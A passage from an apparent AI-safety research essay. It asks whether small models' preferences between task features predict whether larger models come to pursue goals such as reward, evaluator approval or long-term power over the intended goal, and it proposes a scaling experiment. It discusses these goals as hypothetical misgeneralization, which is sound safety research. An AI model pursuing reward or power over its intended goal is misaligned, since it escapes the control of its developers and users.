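One argument against extrapolating from small models' preferences to the goals of future systems is that the goals differ in kind. The word "the" and the end wall are visible in the input, so even a small network can use them. Reward, the evaluator's approval and long-term power are facts about the training process or the future, and a network can aim for them only if it can represent and predict them. Small models mostly lack this ability, so their preferences are no evidence of how a larger model would choose between such a goal and the intended one. Pan and colleagues' networks also changed strategy abruptly when they became able to use a new one, and the toy model implies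 another threshold that depends on the variety of tasks, which most scaling experiments hold fixed. Even without these problems, forecasts from a few models would have wide intervals.

The findings on language models' preferences weaken the case for extrapolating further. The models' rankings shift with the writing task and do not affect the quality of their work, so researchers have no single quantity to plot against scale. This objection may matter less as developers train models to carry out longer tasks, which could make the models' behaviour more goal-directed. But that training would be new, so trends from models without it would be a weak guide to its effects.

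Extrapolating from feature preferences to goals is therefore fairly well supported for goals that refer to visible features of a task, as in CoinRun, and poorly supported for goals that refer to the training process. Researchers could test the first claim now by giving pretrained models of several sizes from one family identical reinforcement learning on tasks where two goals earn the same reward, then testing them on tasks where the two goals lead to different behavior. If the models' preferences between goals followed their preferences between features, the analogy would have direct support.
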